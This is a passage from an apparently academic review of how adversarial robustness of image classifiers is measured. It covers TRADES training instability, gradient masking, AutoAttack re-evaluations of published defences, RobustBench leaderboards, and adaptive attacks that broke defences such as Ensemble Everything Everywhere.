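|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| APGD-CE | 23.93 | 19.24 |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28 | 18.85 |
| FAB | 21.67 | 19.20 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

A developer comparing the runs by PGD-10 would choose the unstable one, which is ahead by 4.3 points and also has the higher clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the unstable run is about half as robust as the regular one. Its attack gap is 18.3 points, compared with 4.1 for the regular run. Different images could explain only a point or two of that 18.3-point gap.

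APGD-CE would have ranked the two runs correctly, although it maximises the same cross-entropy loss as PGD-10. Its 100 steps and adjustable step size account for about half of the unstable run's gap. But APGD-CE still overstates that network's robust accuracy by almost nine points, because Square Attack breaks many more images.

### How often runs become unstable

Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each of 15 combinations of settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten:

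| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, every run was unstable. With β = 3, between none and all ten of the runs were unstable, depending on the batch size and learning rate, so a routine change to either could make safe training unsafe. With β = 6, instability was rare, but ten stable runs don't rule it out.

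Instability also depends on the dataset. With batches of 256 images and β = 3, none of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with all three on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem grows with the number of classes. The comparison is rough because there were very few runs on Tiny-ImageNet, and at β = 1 two of three runs there were unstable, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100, which has half as many classes.

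When Li and colleagues reduced the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, all three runs with β = 1 were still unstable. Average accuracy under PGD-10 was 28.80% for β = 1, 28.49% for β = 3 and 29.40% for β = 6, so the three settings looked about equally robust. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 4.82%, 22.86% and 24.40%. Choosing β by PGD-10 and using clean accuracy to break the near-tie would have led to β = 1, the least robust setting by far.

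### The evidence for gradient masking

Square Attack uses no gradients, so if it succeeds on many images where PGD fails, the gradients are evidently not leading PGD to perturbations that exist. In the unstable run, Square Attack lowered accuracy 16.6 points further than PGD-10 did. A small advantage would prove little, because Square Attack searches for much longer than PGD-10 and was ahead by 0.15 points even in the regular run.

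To follow the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the loss could rise after PGD has finished. Let xᵏ be the image after k steps, x the original image and g the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. Then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x + \delta - x^k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1 - \langle x^k - x,\, g\rangle$$

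The middle expression is the amount the loss would increase in a move from xᵏ to the best point within the limit, if it changed at a constant rate along the way. It can be calculated one colour value at a time. Suppose the limit is 8 levels, and raising a value by one level would increase the loss by 0.01. If PGD has already raised the value by 8 levels, that value contributes nothing to the FOSC. If PGD has raised it by only 3, it contributes 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and if PGD has lowered it by 8, it contributes 16 × 0.01 = 0.16.

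A high FOSC therefore indicates that PGD stopped where the gradient still pointed to large changes. This happens when the loss is so jagged that the gradient keeps changing direction. A low value is less informative because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would miss the kind of masking that Croce and Hein found in very confident networks, whose gradients round to zero.

In one unstable run, the FOSC began to rise sharply at epoch 102, and the gradients at different steps of the attack became much less similar to one another. Accuracy under PGD-10 fluctuated only slightly, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But in another unstable run, with β = 1 and a falling learning rate, PGD-10 accuracy fluctuated strongly.

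Several observations point to the TRADES attack as the cause. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. At epoch 102, the gradient of the divergence term spiked repeatedly while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. When Li and colleagues replaced the TRADES attack with ordinary PGD-10, which uses the correct label, and kept the rest of the loss, the instability almost disappeared. This experiment is stronger evidence than the earlier observations because it changed only the suspected part of the method.

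### Adding noise when the warning appears

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped at epoch 142 and the FOSC fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues suspect that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network away from the jagged region.

Their remedy tries to trigger such an update deliberately. After each epoch they compute the FOSC on the validation images, which takes little extra work because they are running PGD there anyway. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, they refuse to save that checkpoint and add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The table compares this with their other experiments on CIFAR-100, all with β = 3. AWP, or adversarial weight perturbation, is an established method that smooths the loss by disturbing the weights during training. The figures are average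 accuracies in percent:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, regular runs | 53.42 | 24.40 | 20.09 |
| TRADES, unstable runs | 54.24 | 27.63 | 12.92 |
| The unstable seeds with the noise remedy | 52.90 | 24.50 | 19.99 |
| TRADES with ordinary PGD as its attack | 50.26 | 24.22 | 19.98 |
| TRADES with AWP | 57.07 | 31.80 | 16.23 |

The noise remedy raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.1 points on the same seeds, but it looks harmful under PGD-10, the validation attack, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points. AWP looks best under PGD-10, but all ten AWP runs were unstable. Replacing the TRADES attack restored robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

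The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of rejecting suspicious checkpoints. Rejection alone might have been enough if the network was already good before the instability began, but the developer would then lose the rest of the run. In the example where the instability began at epoch 102, that was nearly half the run.

### Beyond TRADES

Li and colleagues used only ResNet-18 networks and images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, so their results don't show how often large networks or ImageNet models have this problem. In the TRADES result of Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the scores from PGD-40 and their final suite differed by only about two points, which agrees with the low rate of instability that Li and colleagues found on that dataset.

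The closest thing to a replication comes from Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*. They trained networks with more than 20 methods, most of them fast alternatives to PGD training, but did not include TRADES. For each run on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, they held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. They then evaluated that checkpoint with both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. These are some of their averages over three seeds, in percent, with the gap in percentage points:

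| Method | Data | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 48.35 | 44.33 | 4.02 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | CIFAR-10 | 55.05 | 50.49 | 4.56 |
| LIET | CIFAR-10 | 56.69 | 49.99 | 6.70 |
| SSAT | CIFAR-10 | 52.40 | 38.33 | 14.07 |
| ELLE | CIFAR-10 | 50.74 | 32.46 | 18.28 |
| NuAT | CIFAR-100 | 25.37 | 14.41 | 10.96 |

SSAT scores four points higher than plain PGD training under PGD-10 but six points lower under AutoAttack. LIET's lead over PGD training with weight averaging also disappears.

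ELLE is the case most like TRADES, because its result depends heavily on the seed. Across three runs, its robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack, compared with 3.46 under PGD-10. With so few runs, these figures imply that every run must have scored at least 46.7% under PGD-10, but at least one must have scored below 7% under AutoAttack. More PGD steps would not have reliably revealed the problem, since every run must have scored at least 37% even under PGD-50.

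Pan found another example while testing his reset method. One network kept a high validation accuracy under PGD-10 although it had lost its robustness on the test set, and he writes that he knows of no validation statistic that would detect this kind of failure. He also wrote *FastAT Benchmark* with Yao, so the two works aren't independent of each other, but both are independent of Li and colleagues. Together they show that the failure also occurs with losses other than TRADES.

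A large gap can occur even when a run hasn't collapsed and the network is still fairly robust. For one fast method that avoided catastrophic overfitting, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap of nearly nine points.

### Warning signs during training

The easiest of several symptoms that developers can check before running a full suite is accuracy under the training attack, which should not exceed clean accuracy. Gomes tested a network trained with FGSM at 16/255 that correctly classified 71.0% of clean images, 88.5% of images after an FGSM attack of that size, and none under PGD.

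The direction of the gradients can give an earlier warning. In Pan's runs, the similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. An epoch had about 380 batches, so a developer who measured the similarity once per epoch could easily miss the decline.

Measures of gradient smoothness are better at revealing a sudden change within one run than at comparing networks. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD attacks on small networks trained on the clothing-image dataset Fashion-MNIST. The loss curves and the similarity between successive gradients looked much the same for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. A smooth gradient is therefore not evidence that one network is more robust than another.

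The most direct check is to run Square Attack on the chosen checkpoint. For the unstable TRADES run, about 287 of 1,000 validation images would survive PGD-10, and attacking these would take at most 1.4 million queries, which is little computation compared with the training run. Square Attack would break at least 166 of these survivors, or 16.6% of the 1,000 images, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so 1,000 images are plenty to detect a failure of this size.

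However, a gradient-free attack can miss the problem too. Gomes tested a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation with PGD and with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Accuracy was 73.5% under PGD and 73.0% under SPSA, but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%. Running PGD with no limit on the perturbation did suggest a problem. It should have succeeded on every image, since it could turn them all into the same grey square, but the network still classified 4% correctly.

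## Re-evaluations of many published models

The training experiments show that an attack gap can be large, but they cover only a few methods. To see how common large gaps are, researchers have run stronger attacks on many published models. In 2020, Croce and Hein collected more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences, and ran AutoAttack on them. The developers had already tested every model with attacks they chose themselves.

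AutoAttack gave a lower score than the published one for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. Their results break down as follows:

| Published score minus AutoAttack score | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 10 |
| 2 to 5 points | 18 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Over 30 points | 8 |

The median loss is 3.9 points. The first row includes the one exception, which scored 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack.

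These differences have causes other than the change of attack. Some developers had tested only part of the test set, so sampling error accounts for some of the difference. Croce and Hein also retrained three models from the developers' code, and a retrained copy may be less robust than the original. Two of those three are among the 13 that lost more than 10 points. On the other hand, several research groups didn't reply to requests for their models or couldn't supply them. If weak defences are harder to obtain, the survey understates the problem.

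### Small and large losses on CIFAR-10

Twenty-eight of the models are CIFAR-10 networks tested at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or 0.031, which makes them easy to compare. Eighteen of them lost at most 5.8 points, and 15 of those lost between 2 and 5. Most of these 18 were trained with variations on adversarial training. The other ten lost at least 11.5 points, and eight of them lost more than 20.

The next table shows nine of the 28. Among those not yet described, Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled images to adversarial training in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Zhang and Xu's *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (2020) proposes the defence that Gomes later tested. Wang and Zhang's *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) perturbs the labels as well as the images. The defence by Mustafa and colleagues comes from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of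 Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The entry for Pang and colleagues is their adversarially trained network, not the one whose robust accuracy AutoAttack reduced to zero.

The PGD column comes from a separate experiment in which Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, using 100 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts. All figures are robust accuracies in percent:

| Network | Published | PGD | Strongest single attack in AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
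|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.86 | 59.54 (targeted APGD-DLR) | 59.53 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.24 | 53.10 (targeted APGD-DLR) | 53.08 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.83 | 44.28 (targeted APGD-DLR) | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 78.94 | 40.73 (FAB) | 40.22 |
| Pang and colleagues | 55.0 | 56.04 | 43.50 (targeted APGD-DLR) | 43.48 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.42 | 37.54 (targeted APGD-DLR) | 36.45 |
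| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.10 | 29.10 (FAB) | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 36.03 | 20.44 (Square Attack) | 18.50 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32 | 13.79 | 0.71 (FAB) | 0.28 |

The PGD column gives a cleaner estimate of the attack gap because both attacks ran on the same network and test images. For the 18 networks that lost little, excluding that of Atzmon and colleagues, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack ranges from 0.8 to 8.9 points, with a median of 2.7. A validation score under PGD-10 would usually exceed the AutoAttack score by more, because ten steps from one start make a weaker attack than 100 steps from five. Pan and Yao's measured gap of 4.0 points for plain PGD training is consistent with this.

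The network of Atzmon and colleagues has a gap of 38.7 points, but its published score was only three points too high because its developers had worked around the failure of cross-entropy. How far a published score exceeds the AutoAttack score therefore depends on both the network and how carefully its developers tested it.

### Errors that a more thorough PGD test would have caught

Of the 13 models that lost more than 10 points, six score at least 13 points below their published figure under this PGD attack alone. The clearest cases are two ensembles from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), tested at a smaller limit of 0.02. Their published scores were 34.0% and 30.4%, but PGD left 6.0% and 0.2%. The developers of these six models could have found much of the error with a familiar attack, without any new loss or any black-box search. (Two of the six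 are the retrained models, so for them the comparison is less certain.)

For the other seven models, PGD gives a higher score than the published one. Their developers had evidently used attacks at least as strong, but still overstated robust accuracy by 11.5 to 40 points.

Two of the seven are networks from Pang and colleagues, one trained adversarially and one not. Changing only the PGD attack's loss, to the CW loss, brings both scores close to AutoAttack's results. The first falls from 56.0% to 44.4% and the second from 85.7% to 0.5%.

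Changing the loss does not fully expose the weakness of the remaining five networks. They include one by Zhang and Xu, two by Wang and Zhang, and networks from *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) and *Sensible Adversarial Learning* (2020). Their accuracy is still 55% to 67% under PGD with the CW loss. It falls to between 37% and 49% under untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five restarts, and to between 30% and 38% when the attack targets each wrong class in turn. AutoAttack's combined score is up to 2.2 points lower than the score under the best single attack. For the 18 networks that lost little, combining the attacks lowered the score by at most 0.5 points.

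These five are among the networks on which PGD works best with very large steps, which is a sign of masked gradients. They still have some robustness, with AutoAttack scores between 27% and 37%, while six of the 13 models ended at about 1% or below.

Used alone, APGD-CE, a better-tuned cross-entropy attack, gave a result below the published figure for only 21 of the 49 models. Targeted APGD-DLR did so for 45, FAB for 39, and Square Attack for 17, including all nine MNIST models.

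### Changed rankings

Zhang and Xu's network had the highest published score of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks, 68.7%, which was 21.7 points above the older network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack it scored 36.45%, 7.6 points below the older network's 44.04%. Its rank fell from first to 19th, while the older network's rose from 19th to 11th.

Eighteen of the networks had higher published scores than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but eight of those scored lower than it under AutoAttack. The eight include four of the five networks with the highest published scores. The remaining one of the five, the network of Carmon and colleagues, rose from third by published score to first under AutoAttack.

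The Spearman rank correlation between two orderings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between published and AutoAttack scores is 0.40 for all 28 networks and 0.96 for the 18 whose scores fell by less than 6 points. The second figure is high partly because this group excludes the networks whose scores changed most. Even so, it suggests that developers can roughly order similar adversarially trained networks without an attack suite, provided that none of them masks its gradients.

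Models in that group with close published scores can still change order. The network of Rice and colleagues has a higher published score (58%) than one from *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (56.30%), but a lower score under AutoAttack (53.42% versus 56.03%).

The published scores came from different attacks. Running the same PGD attack on every network makes the test uniform, but it makes the top of the ranking worse, because any network on which the attack happens to fail ranks too high. Under the 100-step PGD attack, Pang and colleagues' network without adversarial training ranks first of the 28, with 85.73%, although its AutoAttack score is zero. Carmon and colleagues' network ranks sixth under PGD.

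### A checkpoint mismatch on CIFAR-100

Rice and colleagues published a robust accuracy of 28.1% for a CIFAR-100 network, but AutoAttack gave 18.95%. This drop of 9.15 points is about twice that of their CIFAR-10 network. It probably has little to do with the attack, because AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone lowered the score to 20.57%, and Rice and colleagues had used the same loss function.

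Robust overfitting may explain this. The published 28.1% belongs to the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues, which was much more robust than the network at the end of training. In percent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 52.7 | 28.1 | PGD-10 |
| End of training, average of last five epochs | 54.1 | 21.4 | PGD-10 |
| Network tested by Croce and Hein | 53.83 | 20.57 | APGD-CE |
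| Network tested by Croce and Hein | 53.83 | 18.95 | AutoAttack |

The tested network's clean accuracy is 0.3 points from the average at the end of training and 1.1 points from that of the best checkpoint. Its score under the cross-entropy attack also fits a late checkpoint much better. If it were the best checkpoint, a longer attack with the same loss would have lowered its score by 7.5 points, but the same group's CIFAR-10 network scored only about one point below its published result under 100-step PGD.

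Neither paper states which checkpoint Croce and Hein received, so this is an inference. If it's right, 6.7 of the 9.15 points come from comparing different checkpoints, 0.8 from a stronger cross-entropy attack and 1.6 from the rest of the suite. The attacks would then account for 2.4 points, which is an ordinary gap.

The mistake matters beyond that one comparison because RobustBench still listed the network at 18.95% in April 2026, last among 38 CIFAR-100 entries. An early-stopped version would probably score several points higher. Developers can prevent such confusion by publishing the clean accuracy of the exact checkpoint behind each robust score, so that others can check they have the same one.

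### The randomised models

The nine randomised models' scores fell by a median of 22.6 points. A version of JEM, from *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat It Like One* (2020), fell the most, from 47.6% to 9.9% at a limit of 8/255. An ensemble of networks fell the least, from 51.5% to 45.6%.

This evidence is narrower than the count of nine results suggests. The results come from only three papers, and six of them are for three versions of JEM, each tested at two limits. Croce and Hein attacked one version and reused the same adversarial images on the other two. The published JEM figures are also approximate, because Croce and Hein estimated them from results at other perturbation sizes. The losses are too large for these approximations to explain, but they don't show how much a typical randomised defence would lose.

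### Short and long attacks on 42 pretrained encoders

Unlike Croce and Hein, who tested models built to be robust, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 ordinary pretrained vision encoders in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. These networks turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each to recognise 100 of ImageNet's classes. They then attacked the same 994 images with 10-step and 200-step PGD, using five restarts at each of two step sizes.

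The study measured retention rather than robust accuracy. Retention is the share of images classified correctly before the attack for which the correct class still scores higher than the class that was originally second. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, had a retention of 60.1% after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200. Between 10 and 200 steps, retention fell by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

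Retention after 10 steps did not predict which encoders these would be, as its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. The short attack may still help rank encoders, because one with higher retention at that point may tend to end higher if its expected later loss is no larger. But a developer comparing two encoders with 60% retention couldn't tell from that figure which one would later lose 50 points.

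Running the long attack on every encoder would settle the matter, but it would take much more compute. Huang and colleagues report attack times of 2.15 GPU-hours for the 10-step test and 41.03 for the 200-step test. Their main text presents these figures as totals for all 42 encoders, while an appendix describes them as the range of GPU time per encoder. The ratio between them, about 19, is close to the twentyfold increase in steps, which favours reading them as totals.

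### Drift as a warning

Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in data that the short test already produces. Let the margin be the correct class's score minus that of its closest rival, and let g be the margin's gradient at the original image. They record how far the margin falls under a single gradient step and under 10-step PGD, then calculate the drift:

$$\rho = \frac{D_{\text{PGD}} - D_{\text{one step}}}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

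Each D is the fall in the margin under that attack. The denominator is the fall that a single step of length ε would cause if the margin were a linear function of the image. Dividing by it makes the measure independent of the scale of the scores, so developers can compare networks.

Suppose two images each have a margin of 3 and a predicted fall of 2. On the first, one step lowers the margin by 2.1 and PGD lowers it by 2.2, so the drift is 0.05. On the second, one step lowers it by 1.2 and PGD lowers it by 2.2, so the drift is 0.5. Both images survive with a margin of 0.8, and the retention score does not distinguish between them. But on the second image, PGD lowered the margin much further by changing direction after the first step, and a longer search may well lower it more.

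The median drift of an encoder's images had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the encoder's later loss. Because several encoders came from the same families, Huang and colleagues also resampled by family and obtained a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.882 for 11 further encoders held out for checking.

They also considered a developer who wants to find the fragile encoders but can run the long attack on only 11. The 11 with the highest drift are all among the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Five of the 11 with the highest short-test retention are among those 17, about as many as picking at random would find.

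A comparison within a single encoder supports the explanation. Huang and colleagues selected images whose clean margin and fall under 10-step PGD, both relative to the predicted fall, lay within narrow ranges. Of the images where a single step worked about as well as predicted and drift was low, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those where a single step fell well short and PGD made up the difference.

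However, these encoders weren't trained for robustness, and the perturbations were very small. The ℓ2 limit was 0.25, half of what RobustBench uses on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. A second experiment used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.375/255, less than a tenth of RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues chose these limits because larger ones would have left many encoders with almost no surviving images.

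They also tested four adversarially robust encoders at the ℓ2 limit, and none lost retention between 10 and 200 steps. This is reassuring about PGD-10 only at this small limit, where the encoders' margins were large compared with what the attack could remove. It does not show that drift would identify the bad checkpoints of an adversarial training run at 8/255. The 200-step attack is also still PGD, so an encoder that keeps its score under it could fail under a different kind of attack.

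### The RobustBench leaderboards in 2026

AutoAttack has since become routine, so the published score and the suite score are now often the same number. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks had 63 entries when the maintainers described it in *RobustBench*. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 99, ordered by the lowest robust accuracy that any recorded evaluation had found. These were the first five:

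| Place | Work | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | *MeanSparse* (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits*, smaller network | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | *Robust Principles* (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

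The leading CIFAR-10 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images and scored 14.2 points higher than the best one in Croce and Hein's survey. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' network led with 42.67%, which another attack lowered to 42.66%. Neither leaderboard has entries from 2025 or 2026, so both may be missing the best recent models.

Zhang and Xu's network was in 89th place. With its published score of 68.7%, it would have been eighth, six years after publication.

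Another evaluation had lowered the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. Eleven of these reductions were between 0.01 and 0.13 points and came from the developers' own tests with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. The other five were 0.37, 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points, the largest being for the network of Xiao and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, 4 of 38 entries had a lower score, three by at most 0.11 points and one by 2.53.

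Apart from the network of Xiao and colleagues, every reduction above half a point concerns an addition to a network that was already on the leaderboard. MeanSparse makes the features inside a trained network sparser. The other addition, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), passes them through a differential equation. In percent:

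| Addition | Original network, AutoAttack | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse on the *Robust Principles* network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE on a network of Rebuffi and colleagues | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Each addition seemed to improve robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but under the strongest recorded attack each modified network scored 0.4 to 2.4 points below the original. The strongest attack on MeanSparse was Auto-PGD with a substitute for the gradients of the sparsifying step. The strongest on the neural ODE combined AutoAttack with adversarial images made on the original network. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's score as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE but not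 for MeanSparse, which would have taken first place on both lists if ranked by that score.

Large corrections are rare on the RobustBench leaderboards, where 5 of 137 entries have had their scores reduced by more than half a point. This count is a minimum, because RobustBench can list only the attacks that somebody has tried and reported. For 117 entries, the lowest known score is the AutoAttack score, and the leaderboards don't record whether anyone tried a stronger attack on those models and failed.

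## Case reports: defences tested again with attacks designed for them

The largest corrections on RobustBench came from people who adapted an attack to one particular kind of model. Researchers often publish such work as a case report. They read a defence's paper and code and look for the part that stops ordinary attacks. If their own attack stays within the threat model and lowers accuracy below the published score, that score was too high, because accuracy under any valid attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

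A collection of case reports can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general, because researchers pick defences that look interesting or doubtful and have less reason to publish an attack that failed.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues came closest to measuring a rate, because they examined all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, rather than picking cases one by one. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that misled attacks. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of those to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh, Defense-GAN, to 55%. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. Seven out of nine is a rate for one conference in one year. Even if the nine papers were a random sample of a wider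 literature, the 95% confidence interval would be 40% to 97%.

Several of the developers had tested their defences with attacks that were too weak. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random parts of the network on every run, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws and taking many steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend uses a generative model to redraw the image before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack through the whole system as too computationally intensive and likely to suffer from vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues ran the full system forwards but, when computing gradients, treated the redrawing step as if it returned its input unchanged. This method, a simple form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), lowered PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

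In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences whose developers had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team still broke all thirteen defences it examined, and most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. The team told the developers before publication, and all but one group, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

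The thirteen defences are not a random sample either. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers from three leading conferences, with each paper illustrating a distinct idea. When they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they included only one. They didn't drop any case after seeing the result, so selective reporting doesn't explain why all thirteen defences failed. But because they chose for variety, the sample includes few variations on adversarial training, which make up much of RobustBench.

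The developers' own adaptive attacks had failed for avoidable reasons. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that doesn't reliably indicate success, a fault that even cross-entropy can have. For example, one altered image might give the correct class a probability of 40% and two wrong classes 30% each, while another gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 55%. The cross-entropy is higher for the first image (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that found the highest loss would return that image, although only the second changes the predicted label.

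Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. An attack designed for the defence wasn't always necessary. At least four of the thirteen defences were also in Croce and Hein's survey, where AutoAttack showed that the published scores were far too high. The two defences below did much better against AutoAttack.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

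*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that does not use adversarial training. It copies each image at four resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to the copies, and feeds the stack to one network. It also attaches a small classifier to each of many intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the last layer's prediction wrong often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged.

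A rule called CrossMax combines these answers. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that one very confident layer can't dominate. For each class, it then subtracts the highest score that any layer gave that class, and uses the third-highest result as the final score. An attacker who raises one layer's score for the wrong class may achieve nothing, because the third-highest score then comes from another layer.

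A combination of three such networks scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. With some adversarial training, the scores rose to 78.13% and 51.28%. The higher scores would have been records on RobustBench, where the leading networks have 73.71% and 42.67%, but it doesn't accept randomised models.

The evidence was weaker than these figures suggest. The CIFAR-10 score came from 128 images, which gives a standard error of four percentage points. The CIFAR-100 score came from 512 images, and the same table gives a lower accuracy of 37.32% after the suite's two attacks. The higher figure apparently comes from passing the finished adversarial images through the network once more. The network draws new noise on every run, so it can correctly classify an image that fooled it earlier. If a single misclassification counted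 as a successful attack, as is usual in AutoAttack, the defence would have scored below the leader on CIFAR-100.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the developers' public code because the stronger versions weren't available. They found two signs of gradient masking before designing an attack. First, a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random draws. Second, they planted adversarial examples in the network, using the method from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, and the original attack found them only 60% of the time.

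Their main trick was to replace CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, attack that easier version, and then give the resulting images to the real defence. The table shows how each addition lowered robust accuracy, in percent, on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as the developers ran it | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
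| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and one based on Auto-PGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The gap between AutoAttack and the combined adaptive attack is 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, each score has a standard error of three to five points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Even ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps partly averaged out the noise.

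Attacks that produce changes people can recognise as features of the target class are poor evidence that a model is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had offered this evidence for their network, and proposed that a model with this property will usually be robust. Many robust models do have it, but so do their network and ME-Net, a randomised defence that Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020.

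### The error in the first re-evaluation

The first version of the re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack used in that version had exceeded the threat model's perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran in rounds, and each round applied the limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation could therefore reach about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. With the default setting of 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255, which is enough noise to obscure the image.

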